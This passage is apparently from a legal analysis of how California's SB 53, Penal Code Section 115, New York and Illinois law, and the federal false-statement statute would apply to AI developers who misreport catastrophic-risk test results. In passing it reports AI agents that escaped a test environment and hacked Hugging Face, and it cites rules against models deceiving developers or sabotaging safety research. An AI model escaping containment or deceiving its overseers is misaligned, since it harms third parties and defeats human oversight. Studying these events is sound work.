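This reply works well for large developers but badly for smaller ones, which have to publish only basic facts such as a model's release date and intended uses. Smaller developers can avoid the ban by not discussing catastrophic risk. Large developers write their own frameworks, so they can make the ban easier to satisfy by keeping their promises vague. A company that promises "appropriate testing" will find it easier to comply, and to say truthfully that it has complied, than one that promises a specific trial with a 25% threshold. The act requires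 a framework to cover ten subjects, but it does not set a minimum threshold or prescribe particular tests. The ban may therefore make statements about frameworks more accurate but the frameworks themselves vaguer.

### Allegations and lawsuits so far

The first public dispute under SB 53 concerned the wording of a framework. In February, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project argued that this rating triggered protections against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research.

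OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests had not found that ability in the model, but the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that he did not find the documents ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

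The ambiguity would help OpenAI more against an accusation that it made a false statement than against one that it violated its framework. If OpenAI told the public that it had followed the framework, relying on a reasonable reading of unclear wording, the good-faith exception could cover that statement. But a large developer must also comply with its framework, and that duty has no good-faith exception, so OpenAI would have to persuade a court that its reading was correct.

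The state's largest case began in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Most of the act's reportable incidents involve death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. One involves a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk. In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

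California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. The alleged conduct resembles what SB 53 bans, but the complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute.

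The older law gives the state some advantages. It is not limited to catastrophic risk, and according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state is seeking court orders and the surrender of profits as well as $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Four hundred such penalties would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. A court could reach that number by counting each person misled as a separate violation, as California's Supreme Court did in a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopaedia sales.

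OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was filed.

Florida had sued OpenAI in June under its own consumer protection law. Fortune (2026) reported that the state accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving users about ChatGPT's dangers. The suit also names chief executive Sam Altman personally and includes a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). General consumer and fraud law can thus apply to an executive whom SB 53 would not cover.

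### The test case under SB 53

If the company in the test case is a large frontier developer, the statement "Testing found the model below threshold" violates SB 53 no matter which of the six recipients reads it. It is about catastrophic risk because it concerns a model's potential to help with a biological weapon, and it also misstates what the company's framework requires. The exception does not apply because the officer knew the real result.

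The sentence would probably appear on the website in the transparency report, which must summarise the results of the company's risk assessments. The Attorney General could then add a claim that the company had failed to publish a compliant document. The act does not specify how to count violations. If each of the six statements counted separately, the maximum penalty for the lies alone would be $6 million.

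The company would owe that money, not the officer. The staff who ran the trial could report the lie to the Attorney General with legal protection against retaliation if their jobs included managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

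## State crimes of filing a false document with an agency

An officer who sends a false safety report to a California agency may commit a felony even if the report carries no oath. Section 115 of the state's Penal Code, which dates from 1872, punishes anyone who knowingly offers a "false or forged instrument" for filing in a public office. Whether it covers a statement about an AI model depends mostly on the meaning of "instrument", which California judges have disagreed about for more than a century. No reported decision applies the section to an AI safety filing, so one has to reason from cases about other documents, such as fishing logs, property liens and stolen-car reports.

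### Perjury and false filing compared

Section 118 of the Penal Code makes it a crime to willfully state as true, under penalty of perjury, a material matter that one knows to be false. Section 115 is simpler. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 1945* (2025), the standard jury instruction, requires the prosecutor to prove that the defendant offered a false document for filing in a California public office or caused someone to file it, that the defendant knew it was false, and that the law allows that kind of document to be filed.

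| | Perjury (Sections 118 and 126) | Offering a false instrument (Section 115) |
|---|---|---|
| Oath | Required, though a signature under penalty of perjury is enough | Not required |
| Knowledge | The person knew that the statement was false | The person knew that the document was false |
| Materiality | Required | Not an element of the crime |
| Corroboration | One witness's contradiction cannot be the only proof of falsity | No special rule |
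| Longest prison term for one offence | Four years | Three years |

Section 115 covers people who cause a filing, so an officer cannot avoid it by having an assistant submit the document. If the assistant doesn't know that the report is false, only the officer has committed the crime. Section 115 also does not require an intent to defraud, according to ILRC, a legal resource centre that publishes guidance on California offences.

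Perjury law could apply to a careless signer, because section 125 treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement they know to be false. An officer who swears that the company ran a trial, with no idea whether it did, could face a perjury charge. The officer would still have a defence if they honestly believed that the trial had taken place.

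The corroboration rule would rarely help an officer in a case like the test case. It concerns proof that the statement was false, and the company's records would show that novices completed 40% of the steps. The prosecutor could then use a single colleague's testimony to prove that the officer had read the result. The rule would matter more if one evaluator's memory were the only evidence of the score.

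The difference over materiality was settled in the case of Jeffrey Feinberg, who was living in a house that its owners were trying to sell. Shortly before the buyers were due to move in, he filed a lien claiming $18,400, mainly for "extensive" improvements, and the buyers withdrew. The owner said that Feinberg had made no improvements. A jury convicted him of both perjury and offering a false instrument for the same document.

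Feinberg argued on appeal that the jury should have had to find the falsehood material before convicting him of either crime. Justice Kline (1997), in *People v. Feinberg*, rejected that argument as it applied to Section 115, because the section, unlike the perjury section, does not mention materiality and is meant to protect the integrity of public records. In a perjury case, the prosecutor has to show that the falsehood had something like a probable influence on the outcome of the proceeding.

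An officer who reported a 15% completion rate as 12%, with both figures below the threshold, could therefore defend against a perjury charge by arguing that the difference was immaterial. Under *Feinberg*, that would be no defence to a charge under Section 115, although the officer may be able to make a similar argument from the definition of an instrument.

Perjury and filing a false document carry fairly similar penalties. Section 126 sets the term for perjury at two, three or four years, while the law firm Shouse Law gives a maximum of three years for Section 115. Each false document is a separate offence, so a developer that filed four false quarterly summaries would have committed four offences. The maximum total would be about five years rather than 12, because California normally counts each consecutive term after the first at a third of the middle term.

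Courts have often imposed much less. Feinberg received four years' probation for both convictions, with a year in county jail and $14,000 in restitution. Santa Clara County's copy of the *California Penal Code* restricts probation for people with an earlier Section 115 conviction, and for people who made several false filings with intent to defraud and caused losses above $100,000. A first false report about a model's test results would normally fall outside both restrictions.

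Routine regulatory disclosures can also lead to perjury charges. An opinion excerpted by the legal research company Alexi describes *People v. Hedgecock* (1990), which involved a perjury conviction over errors or omissions in disclosure statements required by California's Political Reform Act. The annual certification in SB 1047's June draft would have been similar, since it required an officer to disclose particular information and swear to it.

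### A fishing log as a legal instrument

Richard Powers took paying passengers fishing off the Sonoma County coast. State rules required him to send the Department of Fish and Game monthly fishing reports that included the number of each species caught and the fishing method. Prosecutors alleged that his passengers had taken protected species, kept undersized fish and exceeded their limits, and that he had filed false reports. A magistrate rejected nine counts under Section 115, concluding that a fishing report was not an instrument.

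The magistrate had some old authority for this. In 1913 a California court had limited the word "instrument" to signed agreements that transfer land, create a lien on it, or give someone a right to a debt or duty. A birth certificate did not qualify under that definition. Later courts read the word more broadly, applying Section 115 to an altered restraining order and, in *People v. Tate* (Epstein, 1997), to a false record of a probationer's community service.

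Justice Sepulveda (2004), in *People v. Powers*, reinstated the charges against Powers for a unanimous appeals panel. The panel had to assume that the allegations were true, so it did not decide whether he had lied. It decided that a fishing report required by law was an instrument, relying partly on a case from Washington State about fish buyers. They had filed tickets falsely stating that their fish came from tribal members exercising treaty rights. The Washington Supreme Court's test, which Sepulveda quoted, has two steps:

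1. The false part of the document must concern a material fact.
2. The document must also matter to someone's decisions or rights in one of two ways. Either the law requires or permits the government to act in reliance on the information, or the information materially affects other people's significant rights or duties. In the latter case, the law requiring the filing must also contemplate that effect.

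Powers's reports satisfied both steps. The purpose of the reports was to record the number and type of fish, and the department used the information to manage fisheries and set catch limits, which affected other commercial operators and recreational anglers. Powers argued that a fishing log was too mundane to count alongside wills and deeds, but Sepulveda thought accurate logs were essential to the department's work. She also rejected his argument that the section was unconstitutionally vague, because courts had read it broadly for decades.

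Two features of the decision matter for AI filings. First, Sepulveda held that Section 115 protects documents filed with a public office whether or not the public can inspect them. The reports in this case were confidential, and the public could see only summaries. Second, Powers had sent a regulator information that it needed and could not easily collect itself, much as an AI developer does when it reports a test result, rather than signing a deed or applying for a benefit.

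The status of the test is less certain than the result. The Judicial Council of California says the court in *Powers* adopted it, but the California Supreme Court said in *People v. Murphy* (2011) that the court had quoted it without explicitly adopting it. The Supreme Court also acknowledged that the word "instrument" still had no precise, generally accepted definition. Recent courts have asked whether the document is the kind of public record that Section 115 protects. Under that approach, a required filing has a good chance of qualifying even if it doesn't meet every part of the Washington test.

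The uncertainty also affects whether the falsehood must be material. *Feinberg* held that Section 115 has no materiality requirement, but the first step of the Washington test is whether the falsehood concerns a material fact. If a California court applied the whole test, the officer who changed 15% to 12% could argue that the report was not an instrument because the false figure was immaterial. ILRC thinks courts were mistaken when they mentioned materiality as a requirement of Section 115, and *Feinberg* is the decision that examined the question directly.

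### Applying the test to AI safety documents

The conclusions below are reasoning from *Powers*, since no court has ruled on any of these documents.

The statement of compliance in California's *SB 1047* would have fit the test well. Developers would have had to submit their first statement to the Attorney General within 30 days of a model's release or other covered use. A false test result would have concerned a material fact, and the Attorney General could have acted on the statement by demanding the unredacted safety protocol or by suing.

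A defence lawyer could distinguish Powers's fishing reports because the fish department regularly used them to set limits, whereas the Attorney General had no equivalent decision to make each time a statement arrived. But the test requires only that the law permit the government to act in reliance on the information, and a false "below threshold" could persuade the Attorney General's staff not to ask for the protocol. The missing perjury wording would not help the officer either, since Section 115 does not require an oath.

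Incident reports under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) are probably instruments too. The law refers to "filing the initial report", and the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports. The office may send them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027 it must also produce an annual summary of reviewed incidents. A false report could mislead any of these readers about whether the danger was over.

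The reports do not have to be elaborate. A developer must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The California Supreme Court noted in *Murphy* that no case had identified any formalities that a document needed to be an instrument, and the fishing log was not a formal legal deed. Both points weigh against the argument a developer's lawyer might make, that a few lines on a reporting form are too informal to be an instrument.

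Section 115 covers only false documents, so a developer that falsely tells the police by telephone that nobody is in danger has not violated it, even if the call is SB 53's 24-hour notice of an imminent risk. It also does not punish silence. The Sepulveda court explained that a boat operator who never files a report may violate the fishing rules but has not offered a false instrument. A developer that hides an incident completely would risk SB 53's civil penalty, and could also face a felony charge if it instead filed a false account.

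The summary of risk from internal use, which also goes to the Office of Emergency Services, is a closer case. Its confidentiality does not matter after *Powers*, and a false test result in it would be material.

The second step of the test is difficult to meet because SB 53 does not specify what the office should do with a summary. The duty to review and the annual report both cover incident reports. The office may also pass incident reports and employees' complaints to other authorities, but that provision does not mention summaries. A defence lawyer could argue that the office merely stores the summaries, so nobody acts in reliance on them.

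The prosecutor could answer that lawmakers required companies to report catastrophic risk to the state's disaster agency because they expected the agency to use the information. The agency could question the company or include the risk in its emergency planning. The Judicial Council's notes also describe modern cases as covering documents filed with a public agency that would deceive someone who acted on them as genuine. A court would probably treat the summary as an instrument, but the argument is weaker than for an incident report.

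Section 115 does not cover a safety framework or transparency report posted on a website, because the developer has not offered either document to a public office. The officer in the test case could therefore commit a felony under this section by sending "Testing found the model below threshold" to the Office of Emergency Services, but not by publishing the same sentence online.

SB 1047 would have required developers to publish their safety protocols and send redacted copies to the Attorney General, so a false factual claim in a protocol would have reached a public office. SB 53 requires only publication. Even if a developer chose to email its framework to the Office of Emergency Services, Section 115 might not apply, because the document must be one that the law allows people to file. In an 1890 case, the California Supreme Court found no violation when someone recorded a forged bill of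 sale for a patent, because the law did not allow that document to be recorded.

SB 53 could also let some reports bypass California. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting standard that a developer can follow instead of the state's incident rules, even if that standard requires no report to California. A false incident report sent only to a federal agency would not involve a "public office within this state", so prosecutors would have to rely on the federal false-statement offence.

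Section 115 covers a filing only if it is an instrument and is false. It is an open question whether a half-truth, such as an accurate score reported without its test conditions, makes a document false. The US Supreme Court's reasoning in *Thompson* would help the company, but a California court interpreting a California statute would not have to follow it.

### The argument that SB 53 displaces the felony

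A defendant's lawyer would probably argue that Section 115 no longer applies, because the Legislature wrote a narrower law for AI developers and chose a civil penalty. California courts sometimes hold that a specific law displaces a general crime, and the leading decision on Section 115 went against the prosecutor on that ground.

Melissa Murphy crashed her car, told a sheriff's deputy that someone had stolen it, and signed a theft report under penalty of perjury. A jury convicted her under Section 115 and on two counts of insurance fraud. The California Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Section 115 conviction because the Vehicle Code already made a false report of vehicle theft a misdemeanor for a first offence.

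The court applied the *Williamson* rule, named after a 1954 case. Under it, when a specific law covers the same conduct as a general one, judges infer that the Legislature wanted prosecutors to use the specific law. The rule applies if every element of the general crime has a counterpart in the specific law, or if violating the specific law would necessarily or commonly violate the general one too. Evidence that lawmakers intended otherwise can defeat the inference.

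Murphy's case fitted the rule closely. Anyone who files a false theft report with intent to deceive has knowingly submitted a false document to a public office. The court did not have to define "instrument", because the standard police form was a common way to report a theft and would usually qualify even under the prosecutor's stricter definition.

An officer charged with a felony over a false SB 53 filing could cite *Murphy*, because such a filing would often violate the act's ban on false or misleading statements. The officer could add that lawmakers removed the perjury clause from SB 1047 and, a year later, chose only civil penalties for SB 53. On this view, a felony prosecution would use another statute to restore a punishment that lawmakers had decided against.

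The weakness in the officer's argument is that SB 53's ban is civil. In the cases where *Murphy* reports that a specific law displaced a general crime, the specific law was itself criminal, such as a misdemeanor of welfare fraud or of conspiring to work as an unlicensed contractor, so the defendant still faced prosecution for a lesser crime. If SB 53 displaced Section 115, nobody could prosecute a developer's officer for a false filing under state filing law. A court would want strong evidence that the Legislature intended this, and the *Williamson* cases described in *Murphy* do not establish that a civil penalty can displace a general crime.

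SB 53 and Section 115 also differ in mental state, because only Section 115 requires proof that the developer knew the statement was false. A similar difference helped the prosecutor in *Powers*. A misdemeanor rule punished inaccurate and missing fishing reports without requiring knowledge, and Sepulveda held that it did not displace the felony. Similarly, the vehicular manslaughter law does not prevent prosecutors from charging a driver with murder, because murder requires malice.

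*Murphy* weakens this answer a little. The prosecutor argued that people could also violate the theft-report law by lying orally, which would not violate Section 115, but the court considered only the part of the law that overlapped with Section 115. The officer's lawyer could ask a court to do the same with SB 53 and consider only false statements in state filings. The good-faith exception might help the lawyer's argument, since it excludes honest and reasonable mistakes. However, an honest but unreasonable mistake would still violate SB 53 without violating Section 115.

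SB 53 also has a clause that makes its duties cumulative with those under other law and provides that the act does "not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A defence lawyer could argue that "remedies" usually means civil relief, such as damages, rather than prosecution. But the clause also bars reading the act as relieving a party of duties under other law, which include the duty not to file false instruments. Since the *Williamson* rule gives way to evidence of what lawmakers intended, the clause probably defeats an argument based on that rule.

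SB 53 penalises only the company, so it gives a court no lighter penalty to apply to the officer instead of Section 115.

In *Murphy*, the justices expressly left open whether prosecutors could have charged the false theft report as perjury, which specifically covers sworn lies. A developer's officer who lied in a sworn certification might therefore have faced a perjury charge even if a court held that an AI law had displaced Section 115.

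### What "no criminal penalties" meant in SB 1047

These cases help reconcile the accounts of SB 1047's August 2024 amendments. Wiener's office was right that the amended bill contained no criminal penalties, but that did not make it legal under the Penal Code to lie in the statement of compliance. The statement was probably an instrument, so an officer who knowingly submitted a false one would probably have committed a felony under Section 115.

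This also fits Calvin's reference to existing law on false documents. He did not name the law, but his wording closely resembles Section 115. The Brookings account, in which civil liability replaced perjury, was at best incomplete, because any civil liability would not have prevented a prosecution.

Legislative Counsel's digests are the best evidence for a different view. The earlier digests treated new sworn documents as an expansion of perjury, and by the same reasoning, requiring companies to file a new document would expand the reach of Section 115. Yet the August digest mentioned no crime, and Legislative Counsel marked SB 53 as imposing no local program. Perhaps Legislative Counsel did not think the documents were instruments.

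That is weak evidence, because a digest does not change the law and neither digest discusses Section 115. Legislative Counsel may have recorded only changes to crimes that the bills mentioned, not the general crimes that would apply to any new filing. A judge deciding whether a statement was an instrument would give much more weight to *Powers*.

California's county district attorneys normally prosecute felonies, and the Attorney General can take over when local enforcement is inadequate. SB 53 lets only the Attorney General sue for its civil penalty, but this restriction does not mention prosecutions. A district attorney could therefore charge an officer under Section 115 even if the Attorney General chose not to sue the company.

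### New York's false-filing crimes

New York's law on false filings is easier to apply to AI reports because it defines "written instrument" broadly. The term covers written matter and computer data used to convey or record information, if it could be used to someone's advantage or disadvantage. An emailed incident report should qualify whether or not it resembles a deed.

Under Section 175.30 of the Penal Law, a person commits a misdemeanor by offering a public office a written instrument that they know contains false information, if they know or believe that it will become part of the office's records. The section requires neither an oath nor an intent to defraud, and its text does not mention materiality. The maximum jail term is 364 days.

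Section 175.35 makes the same conduct a felony, with a maximum of four years in prison, if the person intends to defraud the state or one of its public bodies. New York courts have read "defraud" broadly. In *People v. Kase*, a lawyer had filed a false statement with the State Liquor Authority. The intermediate appeals court held that intending to frustrate the state's ability to carry out its own law was enough, even if the state lost no money, and the state's highest court affirmed the decision in 1981.

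Both crimes could apply to incident reports under the RAISE Act. Suppose a model helps an intruder break into a laboratory's systems, and an officer of the developer writes in the report that testing had found the model below threshold, knowing that it was above. That would probably violate Section 175.30. If the officer lied to stop officials from investigating, *Kase* would support a felony charge. No court has considered a RAISE Act report, so this is again an inference.

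As in California, a developer that publishes a false claim about its safety protocol on its website has not offered a document to a public office, unless it also sends the document to the state. The RAISE Act's civil penalties for false statements could still apply.

Another New York law, Section 210.45, makes it a misdemeanor to knowingly make a false statement in a document that carries a legally authorised notice that false statements are punishable. The signer does not have to take an oath. If the state's incident form included such a notice, an officer who lied on it could face this charge as well. Without the notice, prosecutors could still use Section 175.30.

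District attorneys bring most criminal cases in New York. The state's Attorney General can sue developers under the RAISE Act but generally needs separate authority to prosecute, which can come from a request by the head of the state agency whose work the crime affects. The head of an agency that received a false incident report could make that request.

### The narrower criminal law in Illinois

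Illinois appears to have no equally general crime of filing a false document with a state agency. Perjury there is a felony punishable by two to five years in prison, but it covers only false material statements made under oath or affirmation in a proceeding or other matter where the law requires one. A false incident report under Illinois's AI law, SB 315, would therefore be perjury only if the law required the developer to swear to it. An officer who voluntarily swore to a false report might still not be guilty of perjury.

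A prosecutor might instead charge forgery, which in Illinois can cover a document whose contents are materially false, even if the person named as its author really wrote it. But forgery requires an intent to defraud, which the state defines mainly in terms of causing financial gain or loss, or changing someone's rights or obligations. An officer who lied to protect a planned sale of shares would fit that definition better than one who lied to avoid embarrassment.

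In the test case, a prosecutor could argue that the officer wanted to save the company the cost of the extra safeguards, or to escape a legal duty to follow its framework. A defence lawyer would reply that the report did not create or end any obligation, because the duty continued whether or not the state knew about the result. A charge based on the prosecutor's argument is possible, but it would be much less secure than a misdemeanor charge in New York.

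In Illinois, county prosecutors called State's Attorneys handle most criminal cases, and the Attorney General has a more limited role. Requiring an oath on AI safety reports would make the most difference in Illinois. An unsworn lie to an agency is probably already a crime in California and New York, but Illinois prosecutors might have a straightforward charge only if the report was sworn.

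## The federal crime of lying to the government

A prosecutor who lacks a strong state charge, as one might in Illinois, can look to federal law. Section 1001 doesn't require an oath or a particular kind of document, and a lie told in conversation can violate it. But the lie has to concern the federal government's own business, and no federal law requires AI developers to report their catastrophic risk tests. Federal officials learn about those tests mainly through voluntary arrangements and investigations.

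### The elements of Section 1001

Section 1001 applies to anyone who knowingly and willfully does one of the following "in any matter within the jurisdiction" of a branch of the federal government:

- conceals a material fact by a trick, scheme or device
- makes a materially false statement
- makes or uses a document that they know contains a materially false statement

The maximum prison term is five years, or eight if the offence involves terrorism or certain sex crimes. Companies can commit the offence too. The Congressional Research Service gives the maximum fine as $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation, or twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is greater. If prosecutors could prove that a lie let a company release a profitable model months early, the fine could be far larger than SB 53's $1 million maximum. Prison terms would probably be well below the maximum,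 because under the federal sentencing guidelines the offence starts at a low level, which rises mainly with the amount of money lost.

The Supreme Court reads "jurisdiction" in Section 1001 to cover more than the power to regulate. Larry Rodgers, whose wife had left him, wanted federal agents to find her, so he told the FBI that she had been kidnapped and the Secret Service that she was plotting to kill the president. A lower court thought Section 1001 covered only agencies that can make binding decisions. In *United States v. Rodgers* (1984), the Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the term merely separates an agency's official functions from matters peripheral to its business. Investigating kidnappings and protecting the president were official functions, so Section 1001 covered his statements.

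The speaker does not have to know that a federal agency is involved. Esmail Yermian, who worked for a defence contractor, lied about his criminal record and past jobs on a security form he gave to his employer. He said he had not known the form would go to the Defense Department. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1984, ruling that prosecutors did not have to prove he knew.

A one-word denial can also be a crime. James Brogan, a union officer, answered "no" when federal agents asked whether he had taken money from a company whose workers his union represented. Some lower courts had excused simple denials of guilt, but the Supreme Court ended that exception in 1998. Justice Department policy is still not to charge a suspect who merely denies guilt under questioning. The policy does not cover people who volunteer a false account, such as an AI company officer who told a federal investigator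 that "testing found the model below threshold" and went on to describe the trial.

Unclear reporting rules give defendants more protection. When Wilmington Trust, a Delaware bank, reported its overdue loans to regulators, it left out some that had passed their due dates but were being extended. In *United States v. Harra* (2021), a federal appeals court reversed executives' false-statement convictions because prosecutors had not proved the reports false under every reasonable reading of the rules. An AI developer's officer could make the same argument if a federal agency required the company to report "significant" help its models give novices without defining "significant".

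There is no exception for correcting a lie afterwards. A quick correction may still help the defendant, because a false figure that was corrected within ten minutes may not have been capable of influencing anyone.

### Why silence needs a duty to disclose

People are normally allowed to keep bad news from the government, so a prosecutor who charges concealment has to prove that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose. Courts have interpreted that duty narrowly.

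David Safavian was chief of staff at the General Services Administration, which manages federal property. He asked its ethics office whether he could join the lobbyist Jack Abramoff on a golf trip to Scotland, but did not mention that Abramoff was interested in property the agency controlled. Prosecutors argued that once Safavian asked for advice, he had to disclose all the relevant facts. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2008, because starting to talk to the government does not create a legal duty to tell it everything.

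The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied a similar rule in *United States v. White Eagle* (2013). It looked for a statute or regulation requiring the defendant to give specific information to a particular person or body. A general ethical rule that federal employees should report waste and fraud was not enough.

A developer that voluntarily shows federal testers four reassuring results and leaves out an alarming fifth has probably not committed concealment under these decisions. If it adds "these are all our results", it has made a false statement, whether or not it had a duty to disclose the fifth.

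### How federal perjury differs

The general federal perjury law, Section 1621, covers far fewer statements. The speaker must have taken an oath that federal law authorises, or signed a document under penalty of perjury, which has been an alternative to an oath since 1976. As with Section 1001, the falsehood must be material.

Prosecutors charging a lie under Section 1001 don't have to satisfy the "two-witness rule". The Congressional Research Service explains that this rule applies to sworn testimony and, like California's corroboration rule, stops prosecutors from proving falsity by one witness's word alone.

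Both crimes carry a maximum sentence of five years, so lying under oath does not raise the maximum. A company is also more likely to be charged under Section 1001, since courts have convicted corporations under that section but rarely, if ever, of perjury. Another perjury law, Section 1623, drops the two-witness rule, but it applies only to proceedings connected with a federal court or grand jury.

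### The federal testing centre

A small centre in the Commerce Department tests AI models and is the federal body most likely to receive a developer's claims about biological risk. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), companies agreed to share details of their models with it voluntarily. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget was $10 million a year.

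A company that shares information voluntarily still has to tell the truth. Rodgers's call to the FBI was also voluntary. CAISSI cannot approve or block a model, so a defence lawyer could argue that it has no jurisdiction over what a developer tells it. *Rodgers* is a strong answer to that argument, because assessing AI models is CAISSI's official work.

In October, CAISSI and the company Scale AI released a set of 600 chemistry questions intended partly to show how much help a novice could get from a model. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale had already tested about 30 leading models on it. This makes it easier to show that a claim about novices is material. If a developer reports that its model gives novices little help, CAISSI might test another model first or decide not to warn other officials.

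In the test case, an officer who sends "Testing found the model below threshold" to CAISSI has therefore probably violated Section 1001. The officer could face up to five years in prison even though the statement was not made under oath.

Developers may also talk to the federal government under an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* says the order told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for examining powerful models before release. Participating developers would give the government access to some models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The order states that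 it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

Those tests measure cyber capabilities. A false score on a hacking test could influence whether a model qualifies, so it would clearly be material. The false biological result in the test case might be irrelevant to that decision, although officials could still use it for something else.

It is harder to tell whether a developer in this scheme could commit concealment. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the agencies finished the framework in August but the White House had not released it by September. A prosecutor could argue that an agreement requiring a developer to give the government particular results creates a duty to disclose. But *White Eagle* refers to duties in statutes and regulations, and a voluntary agreement is neither.

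### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC can compel companies to answer its questions. A senior official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating AI companies, and *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the inquiry had begun earlier in the year. METR is an independent research group that Anthropic and OpenAI used to analyse incidents involving their AI agents. SB 53's ban on false statements covers only developers, but Section 1001 applies to "whoever" lies, so an outside evaluator that lied to the FTC could violate it.

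On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. They covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

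Under the FTC Act, a company that receives one of these demands must produce the documents with a sworn certificate that it has handed over everything required, and must answer written questions under oath. If a demand covers biological testing and the officer leaves out the 40% result, prosecutors can point to a specific legal duty to disclose it. A false certificate could also be perjury, and falsifying the records could bring obstruction charges.

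The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the FTC intends to question executives under oath, so any who lie would face charges for the same two crimes. A perjury charge would require corroboration, but a Section 1001 charge for the same answer would not.

Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported on 4 November that the FTC had not announced legal action against either company or given a date for the testimony. People at other AI companies had received similar demands. None of this means that anyone has lied to the agency.

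### Statements to Congress

Section 1001 covers Congress less fully than it covers the executive branch. It applies to administrative matters, such as procurement, and to documents that the law requires people to submit to Congress. Otherwise, it covers only statements made in "any investigation or review" conducted under the authority of a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress and in line with House or Senate rules. In *United States v. Pickett* (2004), a false statement to a Capitol Police officer fell outside this provision because it was unrelated to any such investigation or review.

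Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Section 1001 covers a false written reply from the company if the inquiry has a committee's or subcommittee's authority, but probably not if Hawley is writing only as an individual senator. A witness who lies under oath at a committee hearing could also commit perjury.

Many congressional requests to technology companies come from members acting without a committee. In November, 37 House Democrats wrote to Google's chief executive demanding information about student data and safeguards, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Hendrix and Jackson, whose tracker was last updated on 1 December, note that Democrats will control both chambers and their subpoena power from 3 January 2027. Members who can now only send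 letters may then be able to ask the same questions through committees, where lying in reply would be a federal crime.

### The White House accord and the order to report incidents

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement about internal controls and audits. Under the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, an independent committee of each company's board will "oversee and receive reports" from internal teams and outside auditors. The accord does not provide for any reports to a federal body.

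The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor either, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' compliance. A safety team's lie to its own board under the accord is therefore private, and Section 1001 does not normally cover it. If the company repeats the lie to White House officials who ask about its progress, the section probably applies, because the company has made a statement to the executive branch.

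In October, according to Curi, Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, co-chaired by FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, responded to an incident at Anthropic by announcing an industry-wide mandate to report incidents immediately and fix them. A developer that sends the government a false report risks prosecution whether or not the mandate is legally binding.

The mandate's legal status matters more for a developer that sends nothing. Neither Curi nor Infobae identifies a statute or regulation behind it, and without one, prosecutors would have difficulty proving the specific duty that *White Eagle* requires. Silence might anger the White House, but it would probably not be a federal crime on its own.

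### When a lie to a state agency becomes a federal crime

Section 1001 punishes unsworn lies, and its five-year maximum is longer than the four years for perjury in California. But a state perjury clause like SB 1047's could cover lies that Section 1001 does not, because an officer who lies only to a California agency has not necessarily lied in a federal matter.

Federal courts have found a federal link in some false statements to state and local agencies. In *United States v. Penson* (2017), the defendant submitted false pay applications to a local housing agency distributing a federal grant. *United States v. Clark* (2015) concerned false payroll reports sent to a state transport agency for a partly federally funded highway. The federal government need not supervise the project closely. In another housing case, *United States v. Starnes* (2009), an appeals court found it enough that the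 federal housing department could have exercised authority over the project.

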